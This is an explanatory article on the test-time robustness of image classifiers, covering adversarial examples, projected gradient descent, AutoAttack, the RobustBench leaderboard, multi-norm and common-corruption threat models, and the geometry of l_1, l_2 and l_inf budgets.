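# Threat models for test-time robustness: adversarial norms, common corruptions and combined benchmarks

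## Test-time perturbations, attacks and robust accuracy

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Its developers train it on one collection of labelled pictures and then count how often it gives the right label on another, the test set. The count is a guide to future use only if future pictures resemble the test set, and often they do not. Someone may have altered a picture to cause a mistake, or the camera, the weather or the file format may have degraded it. Any such change to an input before it reaches the model is a perturbation. Test-time robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving right answers despite perturbations, and it depends heavily on which perturbations are considered. A threat model specifies which perturbations a model may face and how an attacker or a random process picks them.

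A classifier takes an image as a vector of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and often divided by 255 to fit the range from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each. Images from ImageNet, a much larger collection, have 150,528 values at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. A perturbation is a vector of the same length that is added to the image, and a norm measures its size. The l_2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, and the l_inf norm is the largest change to any single value. The budget, written epsilon, is the largest size an attack may use. Under an l_inf budget of 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, an attacker may change all 3,072 values by up to 8 steps each on the 0 to 255 scale.

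The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates poisoning from evasion. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data or with the model during training. In evasion, the attacker changes only the inputs to a trained model. Backdoor attacks need both, because the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later shows it to the trained model. Test-time robustness takes the trained model as given, so it does not cover poisoning.

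### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a perturbation computed to make a model err. NIST traces early cases to spam filters in 2004. The modern literature starts in 2013, when two groups independently searched for such perturbations using a model's gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes to the input alter the output fastest.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change, in the l_2 norm, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found one for every sample they tried. AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled altered pictures of assorted objects "ostrich" at an average distortion of 0.0065, less than 2 of the 255 brightness steps.

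The other group fixed a budget and looked for the most damaging change within it. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that they reposted later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) made a simple linear classifier read a handwritten "3" as a "7". They capped the total change at 5,000 grey levels over 784 pixels, or about 6 levels per pixel. They also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, and a linear detector almost always failed once they added 5 to 10 keywords to a file. Researchers still use both formulations, the smallest change that works and the worst change within a budget.

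An adversarial perturbation can cause far more errors than larger random noise. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on a small network for handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 raised its error to 100%, while random Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors and noise of size 0.3 caused 5%. Even noise that made the digits hardly readable to a person left accuracy at 51%. An attack searches for a direction that causes errors, whereas random noise has no particular direction and most directions are harmless. Common corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG artefacts, are synthetic versions of ordinary image faults. Testers apply them without regard to the model, and benchmarks score them by average accuracy.

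### Projected gradient descent

An attacker's access to the model determines what they can compute. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be confidence scores (a score-based attack) or just the final label (a decision-based attack). NIST considers black-box attacks more practical. The argument for white-box testing is that it shows how a model performs against the worst-case adversary, and the main robustness benchmarks assume white-box access.

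The basic white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2017) made the usual test. Under an l_inf budget, it works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Run the model on it and compute the loss, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the right label.
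3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixel values. (Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights; here the weights stay fixed.)
4. Move every value by a fixed step, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
5. Project: pull back any value that has left the budget or the range from 0 to 1. Then return to step 2.

In symbols, with α for the step size, L for the loss, y for the right label and Π for the projection:

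x_next = Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10. A pixel value that was originally 120 can then range from 112 to 128. For an l_2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient, and the projection shrinks any longer perturbation back to length epsilon. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size epsilon.

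### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. An image that the model misclassifies when unaltered counts as a failure, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

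Nobody can measure robust accuracy directly on a large network. Even with only whole brightness steps, a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8 has about 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, which makes some 10^3780 candidate images. Computing the exact answer is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. So researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Finding a misclassified candidate proves that the network is not robust on that image, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is, because the attack may have been too weak. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

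Accuracy under a given attack can be a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that was trained to resist attack and had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. The same network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that, for one image and one model, no allowed perturbation changes the label. Proof methods fail on many images that are safe, so the share of certified images is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues find that this bound is often far below the true value, especially for models not trained with certification in mind, and their benchmark reports only upper bounds. The two bounds can be close, though. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) cites a proven lower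 bound of 93.32% for one handwritten-digit classifier built for certification, and its own attacks give an upper bound of 93.96%, which leaves 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided.

### AutoAttack

Most models have no useful certificate, so estimates of their robustness depend entirely on the quality of the attack. Croce and Hein identified two problems with ordinary PGD. First, a fixed step size can leave the search stuck at a mediocre point. Second, when a model is almost certain of the right label, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. A developer can produce this effect by multiplying all of a network's raw output scores by a large constant, which does not change its decisions or make it more robust.

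Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune.

The first is Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It runs for 100 iterations, starting with a step size of twice epsilon. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, and resumes from the best point so far.

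The second attack is Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. Its basic form divides the gap between the right label's score and the highest wrong label's score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all scores by a constant does not change this ratio, so the trick described above no longer works. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn.

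The third attack is FAB, again with nine targets. It searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, much as Szegedy and colleagues did, and succeeds if that perturbation fits the budget. The last is Square Attack, a score-based black-box method that tries up to 5,000 random changes and needs no gradient.

An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks. Each later attack therefore runs only on images that survived the earlier ones, which saves time without changing the result. Croce and colleagues' software page gives an example with 50 CIFAR-10 images and the two Auto-PGD attacks. The model initially classified 46 images correctly. The cross-entropy attack broke 19 of these, and the next attack broke 1 of the remaining 27. That left 26 of the 50 images, a robust accuracy of 52%.

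Using several attacks matters because a single attack can fail almost completely. A classifier by Pang and colleagues had 93.52% clean accuracy, which fell to 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the targeted ratio attack. Croce and Hein ran the full sequence of attacks on 49 deterministic models from published defences. In all but one case they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the gap exceeded 10 percentage points.

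AutoAttack is still the de facto standard according to *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), but the robust accuracy it measures is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it. A classifier by Xiao and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues then reduced it to 7.40% by rerunning Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one. Shortcuts in the evaluation inflate robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a version of AutoAttack that saves compute by omitting FAB and using 40 steps instead of 100 and a quarter of the test images. Its scores were about 0.5% above the official ones. This difference is harmless when every model in a comparison is evaluated the same way, but it can mislead readers who compare the scores with a public ranking.

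### Adversarial training

The most successful defence so far is to train on attacked images. Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested this, but generating the examples took too much computation at the time, according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem: find the weights that minimise the average loss when an attacker gives each image the allowed perturbation that maximises its loss. In practice, they ran PGD on each batch of training images, then updated the weights on the attacked versions with the correct labels. At a budget of 8, networks trained on the weaker FGSM attack resisted FGSM but not PGD. Adversarial training requires more computation, since several attack steps precede every weight update, and it lowers clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that reached 87.3% with adversarial training reached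 95.2% without it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average gap of 7.9 points among 41 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models for which the clean accuracy of the same architecture under ordinary training was known.

### RobustBench

Most of these results appear on RobustBench, a public leaderboard where Croce and colleagues keep separate rankings for l_inf attacks, l_2 attacks and common corruptions. By July 2026, Bunzel had counted 186 adversarially trained models on the attack leaderboards, 98 of them under the CIFAR-10 l_inf budget. An ordinary classifier in that ranking has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The best entry on the project's software page has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

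A new entry needs a public paper and the trained weights, and the maintainers run the evaluation themselves. They exclude three kinds of model because standard attacks tend to fail on them even though these models are no more robust.

- Models whose gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere, for instance because they round pixel values to a few coarse levels. Gradient attacks get no direction, and the alternatives are either weaker or need tailoring to each model.
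- Models with a random component. The same image can receive different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy no longer means the same thing, and the randomness makes the gradients noisy.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each input before answering. Computing gradients through that loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues concede that this restriction may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable numbers to accepting more kinds of defence. The restriction excludes randomised smoothing, which NIST lists among the most promising defences, because it relies on random noise.

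For the models it admits, the benchmark's software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, because a black-box attack should not do better than attacks with access to the model's weights. The maintainers also accept results from outside attacks and list the lowest known robust accuracy next to AutoAttack's figure. These results can change the order at the top of the table. Bunzel reports 75.28% under AutoAttack for a model called MeanSparse, which would rank it first. The project's own page ranks it second, at 73.10%, presumably because a stronger attack has since lowered the figure.

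*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that entries differ in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic data, so a higher rank need not mean a better training method. Ranks also do not carry over from one leaderboard to another. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest simulated fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for the ordinary classifier and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three models trained against l_inf attacks. Averaged over all corruption types, however, adversarial training does improve accuracy.

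## A threat model as a set of perturbation types

RobustBench keeps a separate leaderboard for each kind of perturbation, but a deployed classifier may encounter several. A benchmark that covers them together needs a threat model that lists several sets of allowed changes around each image and gives a rule for picking a change from each set.

### From one perturbation set to several types

Take an image x with the correct label y. For a norm p and a budget ε, the perturbation set is

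Δ_p = { δ : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε }

A classifier is robust at x if it returns y for x + δ for every δ in Δ_p. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, also require x + δ to be an image, with every value between 0 and 1. The set of allowed perturbations therefore depends on the image. Under an l_inf budget of 8/255, for example, a value of 250/255 can rise by only 5/255 before it reaches 1.

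Norms are only one way to define the set of allowed perturbations. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) uses a constraint function C, which maps each image to all the altered versions an attacker may submit in its place. This function can also describe attacks that shift pixels sideways or recolour an image. Such changes can look slight but be large in every norm.

A threat model can also list several perturbation types. Croce and Hein's multiple-norm robustness requires a classifier to withstand any l_1, l_2 or l_inf perturbation within that norm's budget. Such a list doesn't specify whether the attacker may also combine types on one image. CARBEN, a benchmark that Dai and colleagues discuss, allows this. It applies rotation, colour changes and an l_inf attack one after another and searches for the most damaging order.

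Within each type, something has to choose the actual perturbation. For an attack, the rule is to do as much damage as possible. Dai and colleagues write it as a perturbation function of the image, its label and the model h, with ℓ for the loss:

P_C(x, y, h) = the x′ in C(x) that maximises ℓ(h(x′), y)

For a common corruption, a program applies noise or blur at a set severity, and h plays no part.

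The meaning of "threat model" varies. Croce and colleagues define it as a single set Δ of allowed perturbations, so each RobustBench leaderboard has its own threat model. In a combined benchmark, the threat model is the whole list of perturbation types.

### The test set-up of *A Guide to Robust Generalization*

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is a combined benchmark of this kind. It defines the set of perturbation types as

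τ = { ∅, ∞, 1, 2, common }

where ∅ stands for clean images and the numbers for the three norms. For each type z, T_X(z) is the distribution of images that carry a perturbation of that type. A model's score on a type is its accuracy on images from that distribution.

The compact notation hides a difference between attacks and corruptions. A tester can add noise to 1,000 images once and test every model on the same files. AutoAttack runs a new search against each model, so T_X(2) is a different collection of images for each one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that there is no fixed distribution if the attack depends on the model's parameters. Dai and colleagues' perturbation function makes this dependence explicit by taking h as an argument.

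*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on reliable machine learning, studies fine-tuning, in which developers take a network pretrained on a large dataset and continue training it on a small one. The study covered every combination of 40 pretrained networks, two training losses, three fine-tuning protocols and six datasets. This produced 1,440 trained classifiers and, with five perturbation types, 7,200 accuracy figures.

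The attacks during fine-tuning are all of one type, 10 steps of Auto-PGD under an l_inf budget of 4/255. One loss is ordinary adversarial training. The other, TRADES, combines the usual loss on the clean image with a penalty that grows as the predictions for the clean and the attacked versions diverge. The tests cover more:

| Type | Strength at test | Choice of perturbation | Part of fine-tuning? |
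|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | none | yes, in the TRADES loss |
| l_inf | 4/255 | AutoAttack | yes, at the same budget |
| l_2 | 2.0 | AutoAttack | no |
| l_1 | 75 | AutoAttack | no |
| Common | severity 3 of 5 | corruption software | only in part |

The study describes all five types as unseen during training, but its own description of the training supports this only for the l_1 and l_2 attacks and most corruptions. Fine-tuning uses l_inf attacks throughout, at the same budget as the test, and the data augmentation randomly varies brightness and contrast, which are both on the list of corruptions.

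To save computing time, the tests use at most 1,000 images per dataset, sampled to keep the class proportions. The smallest dataset, satellite pictures of land use, has 420 test images. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 2.4 points with 420. Small accuracy gaps between two classifiers on a single dataset and perturbation type are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

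### One perturbation per image or all of them

The paper's main text lists 11 corruptions: snow, brightness, contrast, two kinds of noise, three kinds of blur, JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic distortion. With AutoAttack's four methods in each of three norms, the total is 23 perturbations. The appendix lists three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse) instead of two, which brings the total to 24.

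Both totals count perturbation types and search methods together. Snow and blur change an image in different ways, while AutoAttack's four methods all search the same set of perturbations. An l_2 perturbation of length 2 belongs to the threat model regardless of which method finds it.

The mismatch of one corruption probably has little effect on the scores. How the program assigns perturbations to images could matter far more. The appendix mentions only an iterator that moves through the possible perturbations "for each image in the test set". This could mean that each image gets one perturbation, with Gaussian noise for the first image, shot noise for the second, and so on, or that the program runs through the whole list for every image.

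A classifier that is always wrong under impulse noise and right on every other image would score about 92% if the program assigned each image one of 12 corruptions in equal proportions. If every image were tested under all 12, the classifier would still score about 92% when the benchmark averages the outcomes, but 0% when an image counts only if the classifier gets all 12 versions right. Assigning one corruption per image estimates the average with less compute, but it leaves about 83 images per corruption, or 35 for land use. That is too few to tell which corruption causes the errors, unless the effect is very large.

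Testing each image with only one of AutoAttack's four attacks would overstate robustness, since an image should count as robust only if it survives all four. The classifier by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the targeted ratio attack. If the images were split evenly among the four attacks, and the other two also succeeded every time, the classifier would score about 22%, though its true robust accuracy is zero.

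The ranking table gives some evidence of how the study handled corruptions. For each classifier design, the table lists the sum of 30 accuracies, from six datasets and five types. Multiplying these sums by 63,000 gives whole numbers, within the rounding of the six printed decimals. This fits a single right-or-wrong outcome per image, whereas averages over 11 or 12 corruptions would leave finer fractions. The pattern fits both assigning one corruption to each image and counting an image as correct only if all 12 versions are classified correctly, and it doesn't show how AutoAttack was run. It also conflicts with the stated sample sizes of 1,000 and 420 images, for which multiplying by 21,000 should give whole numbers but doesn't for the top-ranked design. A land-use test set of 252 or 630 images, instead of 420, would fit.

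### What the developer knows in advance

The meaning of a score against five perturbation types depends on whether the developer trained on all five or on one. Dai and colleagues express this difference as a game.

1. Whoever sets the problem fixes K, the set of perturbation functions that can occur at test time. They also fix a threshold γ and a knowledge set K_learner, which holds the perturbation functions the developer may use and is no larger than K.
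2. The developer trains a model h with the training data and with information about the perturbations in K_learner only.
3. The developer wins if err(h; K) / min err(h*; K) ≤ γ, where h* ranges over all models of the same class. Otherwise the attacker wins.

The division in step 3 compares the developer's model with the best possible one, since some attacks may defeat every model. If the best model errs on 40% of inputs and γ is 1.25, the developer wins with an error of up to 50%. Dai and colleagues' competitiveness ratio, a score for ranking models, uses the same idea. The error can be an average weighted by how often each attack occurs, the error under the worst attack, or a list of errors with a separate threshold for each attack.

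If K_learner equals K, the developer has full knowledge. Most work on defending against l_1, l_2 and l_inf attacks together falls into this case, because the researchers train and test on the same attacks. If the two sets don't overlap, the developer has no knowledge. Dai and colleagues give the example of a developer who prepares for imperceptible changes but faces an attacker who pastes visible patches onto images. Partial knowledge lies between these cases and, in their account, includes robustness to "unforeseen" attacks. They consider it the most realistic case for image classification, because attackers can still use every published attack as well as new ones.

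Full knowledge depends on the strength of an attack as well as its type. A developer who trains a model against l_2 attacks up to 0.50 no longer has full knowledge if the model faces one of 0.51. Full knowledge can also be lost when a defence is tested on a new benchmark. Dai and colleagues tested 16 models on nine attack types at 20 strengths each, and none of the models had been trained on all of these attacks. Some of the models' developers had full knowledge of the attacks in their original papers but only partial knowledge of those in the new benchmark.

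*A Guide to Robust Generalization* is a partial-knowledge test, since the developer knows the l_inf attack and the clean images. Its l_1 result taken alone is closer to the no-knowledge case, because K then contains only one attack, which the developer never used. The researchers chose learning rates and similar settings by the training loss on validation images, which involves only l_inf attacks. But a reader who picks the top design from the published ranking is using results for all five types, so none of them is still unforeseen for that reader.

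### The premises behind the standard view

Norm-bounded testing rests on assumptions about the images and about the attacker. Every allowed perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. The tester knows the set of perturbations in advance. The attacker stays inside it. Gilmer and colleagues question all of these, and their starting point is what real attackers can do. They distinguish five degrees of freedom:

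- The attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that nobody could detect.
- The attacker receives an image and may change it at will, provided the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television, because the viewers will put up with it.
- The attacker may submit any input that looks genuine to a person. A banned visitor who must get past both a face-recognition camera and the guards needs a disguise of this kind.
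- The attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload, such as an advertisement in a spam message or a working piece of malware.
- The attacker may submit anything at all, for example to unlock a stolen phone.

Well over fifty papers on defences followed what Gilmer and colleagues call the standard rules, under which the attacker receives a random image from the data and may add a perturbation of norm up to ε. The closest match to these rules on their list is the undetectable change, the only entry for which they could find no convincing real-world case.

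Croce and colleagues say they take their budgets from the literature, where researchers chose them so that the true label should stay the same. This is plausible for small budgets, but a norm is a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but produces a large perturbation in any norm. Two images at the same l_2 distance from an original can also look very different from each other.

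A larger budget does not solve the problem, as Gilmer and colleagues showed with handwritten digits. They tested the strongest known defence at the time, a network from Mądry and colleagues that nobody had broken within its l_inf budget of 0.3. An attack that changed only background pixels and left the digit readable reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Another attack, which required no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the image at a random angle, and the median number of tries before an error was 6. The background changes were so large that a norm ball big enough to include them would also contain images of other digits, violating the premise that all images in the ball share a label.

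Common corruptions also rely on the premise that the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, which is less certain for some datasets than for others. A blurred cat is still recognisable as a cat, but one of the benchmark's datasets involves distinguishing 100 aircraft variants, and blur or pixelation may remove the details that separate them.

Whether we can assume the tester knows the set of perturbation types depends on whether the attacker or the developer moves first. If the attacker must choose a method before the developer trains, the developer can collect samples and train on them. This is possible with common corruptions, because the software that generates them is public and doesn't adapt to the model. Under the standard rules, the developer moves first and must withstand any attack that follows. Gilmer and colleagues call the range of content-preserving changes largely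 unexplored, so no list of them can be complete. They suggest withholding whole families of transformations from training and testing on those. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* does something similar when it trains on l_inf attacks and tests on other types, although its list is still finite and public.

An attacker will go outside the set of perturbations if that is easier. A popular example of an attack is a stop sign with subtle changes that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues contrast this with a photograph of a stop sign that someone has knocked over. Knocking over a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning, works from every angle and already happens.

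Their simplest example, the "test set attack", involves no perturbation. The attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this easier. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 4.8% of clean images with ordinary training and 12.7% with adversarial training, so the attacker needs on average about 21 tries against the first version and 8 against the second. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* includes clean images in its threat model, which at least shows this loss of accuracy.

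Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, dissented on this point in the same paper. For security, Goodfellow argues, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. FGSM, the single-step attack, reaches only a vanishingly small part of the space of images, yet it finds an error almost every time on most undefended models. The right balance between clean and robust accuracy then depends on how often an attacker is present. Let a be clean accuracy and r robust accuracy, with subscript 0 for an undefended model and 1 for a defended one. The defended model makes fewer errors overall if the share of inputs that come from an attacker exceeds

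(a₀ − a₁) / ((a₀ − a₁) + (r₁ − r₀))

The break-even share is 7.1% in an example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce. It is about 1.5% with the RobustBench figures given earlier, where an ordinary classifier has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, and the best entry has 93.68% and 73.71%. The formula still assumes that the attacker stays within the l_inf budget.

### Necessary but not sufficient

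Croce and colleagues cite Gilmer's criticism and reply briefly that robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations is necessary but not sufficient. If a realistic attacker can make every change in Δ and others besides, a model's accuracy against that attacker cannot exceed its robust accuracy on Δ. A low score on Δ therefore rules out robustness to that attacker, but a high score does not establish it.

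This argument is sound wherever the attacker can set individual pixel values, for instance by uploading a file. It is weaker for the stop sign, because someone with stickers and paint cannot produce most of the perturbations in an l_inf ball. The ball is then not a subset of the available attacks, so a model could fail the norm test and still be safe from that person.

Other defences of the standard rules do not rely on security. RobustBench lists uses of norm-bounded robustness in transfer learning, interpretability and the training of image generators. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and two co-authors meant the norm-bounded version as an easily evaluated toy problem, and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018, the solutions did not seem to carry over. Testing on perturbation types not used in training checks this directly, whatever one thinks of the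 security argument.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites both accidental faults and deliberate attacks as motivation. Gilmer's criticism barely applies to the corruption results, which assume no attacker, but it applies fully to the three attack norms, because sensor noise is not optimized to make a model fail.

### What a specification must fix

A RobustBench evaluation takes one line of code that names the model, the dataset and the threat model. The library and its conventions determine the other settings. A benchmark that combines several perturbation types needs a more detailed specification before two laboratories can expect the same score.

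- The test images. A sample needs a list of the chosen images or the random seed that produced it, and the size to which the tester scales them. The order matters too if the program deals perturbations out in turn.
- The scale of each budget. An l_1 budget of 75 assumes pixel values from 0 to 1. On the scale from 0 to 255, the same number allows 255 times less. Many models also normalise their inputs, and the attack has to work on the pixels before that step. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* ensures this by building the normalisation into the model.
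- The attack, with its version, number of steps, restarts and random seed. "AutoAttack" alone is not enough: Dai and colleagues used two of its four methods to save time.
- The attacker's access to the model, and any limit on queries.
- The corruption software, as well as the names and severities of the corruptions. According to MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking*, the imagecorruptions package differs from the original ImageNet-C code. Its developers adapted it to images of any size and rewrote motion blur and snow to avoid a Linux-only library, so "snow, severity 3" can mean two different pictures. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* credits one set of tools in its main text and another in its appendix.
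- The assignment of perturbations to images: one each or all of them, and whether an attacker may combine types on the same image.
- The rule that turns several outcomes for one image into a score, such as an average or a requirement to survive everything.
- The developer's knowledge set, including any perturbations that influenced data augmentation, tuning or the choice of the final model. Two laboratories that train their own models need this to get the same number. Two that test the same finished model need it to agree on whether the attacks were unforeseen.

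## What the l_1, l_2 and l_inf budgets each allow

The usual budgets for attacks on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in the l_inf norm, 0.5 in the l_2 norm and 12 in the l_1 norm. These numbers can't be compared directly because they are lengths in different norms, so the larger l_1 budget doesn't mean that the l_1 attacker has the most freedom. Each budget allows some perturbations that the other two forbid.

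### One perturbation, three lengths

Let δ_1, …, δ_d be the changes to the d values of an image. Then

‖δ‖_1 = |δ_1| + … + |δ_d|

‖δ‖_2 = √(δ_1² + … + δ_d²)

‖δ‖_inf = the largest |δ_i|

An l_inf budget limits the change to each value in the image separately. Changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so an attack typically makes a faint change across the whole image.

An l_1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all the values in an image. A budget of 12 on the 0 to 1 scale equals 3,060 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, which the attacker can distribute in any way. Changing each of the 3,072 values by one step would exceed this budget, but it is enough to change 12 values from 0 to 1, which turns four black pixels white. An l_1 attack therefore tends to make large changes to a few values.

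The l_2 budget is also shared, but each change counts by its square. Doubling the change to one value uses four times as much of the budget, which discourages very large changes, while tiny ones use almost none. An l_2 attack typically makes moderate changes, concentrated in the regions of the image where the model is most sensitive. This concentration comes from the model's gradient, since none of the three norms depends on where the values are in the image. Shuffling the entries of a perturbation leaves all three norms the same.

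Some attacks use a fourth measure, l_0, which counts the changed values, however large each change is. It isn't strictly a norm, since doubling a perturbation doesn't double the count. *Adversarial Frontiers* groups l_0 and l_1 as measures for sparse attacks, and l_2 and l_inf for dense ones. It warns that a model that resists dense changes may be much weaker against sparse ones.

Some examples for a CIFAR-10 image:

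| Change | l_inf length | l_2 length | l_1 length | Allowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.031 | 0.5 | 12 | |
| All 3,072 values by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | l_inf only |
| All values by 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.50 | 27.6 | l_inf and l_2 |
| 12 values from 0 to 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | l_1 only |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | l_1 and l_2 |
| One value by 0.3, the rest by 0.007 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 21.8 | l_2 only |

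The set of perturbations within a budget is called a ball, although the l_inf ball is really a cube. Changing every value by 8/255 reaches a corner of that cube. Its l_2 length is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, and its l_1 length is 3072 × 8/255, or about 96. Since each norm allows at least one change that both others forbid, no ball contains another. In general, for norms p < q, neither ball contains the other if

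ε_q < ε_p < d^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q

For l_1 and l_inf on CIFAR-10, this means any l_1 budget between 0.031 and 96.4.

Two norm balls can share most of their volume even when neither contains the other, so it matters which parts of the balls real attacks reach. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) tested this on undefended networks for four datasets, with smaller budgets than usual. None of the l_1 attack's perturbations fell inside the l_inf ball, and none of the l_inf attack's fell inside the l_1 ball, even though most of the l_1 ball's volume lay inside the l_inf ball. A random point in the l_1 ball typically makes small changes to many coordinates, whereas attacks search for the ball's extreme points. More of the l_2 attack's perturbations fell inside the l_inf ball, with 16% on CIFAR-10 and all of them on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten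 digits.

### Pixel limits and the l_1 attack

Valid images have values between 0 and 1, and this limit matters most for l_1. Without it, the best l_1 attack on a linear model would use the whole budget on the value with the largest gradient, so a budget of 12 could raise a pixel value from 0.4 to 12.4. An l_inf budget of 8/255 is small enough that most values can change by the full amount and stay within the valid range.

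Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, point out that the real l_1 threat model is the overlap between the l_1 ball and the box of valid images. They derive the steepest step inside this overlap. The attacker takes the values in order of gradient magnitude, largest first, and pushes each all the way to 0 or 1, whichever raises the loss, until the budget runs out. If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, each push would use half a unit on average, and a budget of 12 would reach about 25 values. The 12 complete flips in the table are possible only if the image has enough values already at 0 or 1.

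Earlier l_1 versions of PGD projected the perturbation onto the l_1 ball after each step and then clipped the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Each operation is correct alone, but together they waste part of the budget. Take an image with two values, 0.9 and 0.3, and an l_1 budget of 0.5. Suppose a step raises the values by 0.8 and 0.5. The l_1 projection takes 0.4 off each change, leaving 0.4 and 0.1. Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1, because 0.9 can rise no further, so the attack uses only 0.2 of its budget. The nearest point that satisfies both limits raises the values by 0.1 and 0.4, which uses the whole budget. Croce and Hein show how to compute this projection exactly in essentially the same time as the ordinary l_1 projection.

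The other weakness was a fixed number of changes per step. SLIDE, an l_1 attack from Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, changes the values with the largest gradients, usually the top 1%, or about 31 values on CIFAR-10. This is much better than changing one value at a time, but the best number depends on the image and the model. Croce and Hein's attack, l_1-APGD, adapts it as it goes:

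- It starts by changing a fifth of all values at each step, which explores the ball quickly.
- At regular checkpoints, it counts how many values the best perturbation so far has changed, and divides by 1.5 to get the number for the next steps.
- If that number has stopped falling, it reduces the step size. Otherwise, it returns to the full step size and restarts from the best point.
- It spends the first 30% of its iterations in a ball three times too large and the next 30% in one twice too large. The strongest perturbations tend to lie on thin edges of the permitted set, which are hard to reach from inside it but easy to approach from a larger ball.

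Croce and Hein combined this attack with l_1 versions of FAB and Square Attack to extend AutoAttack to the l_1 norm. Under the new test, several models had lower l_1 accuracy than originally reported. Two models by Maini and colleagues, trained against all three norms, fell from 54.0% to 46.8% and from 53.0% to 46.5%. A model by Xu and Yang fell from 59.63% to 7.6%. Older l_1 figures are therefore hard to compare with newer ones, even at the same budget.

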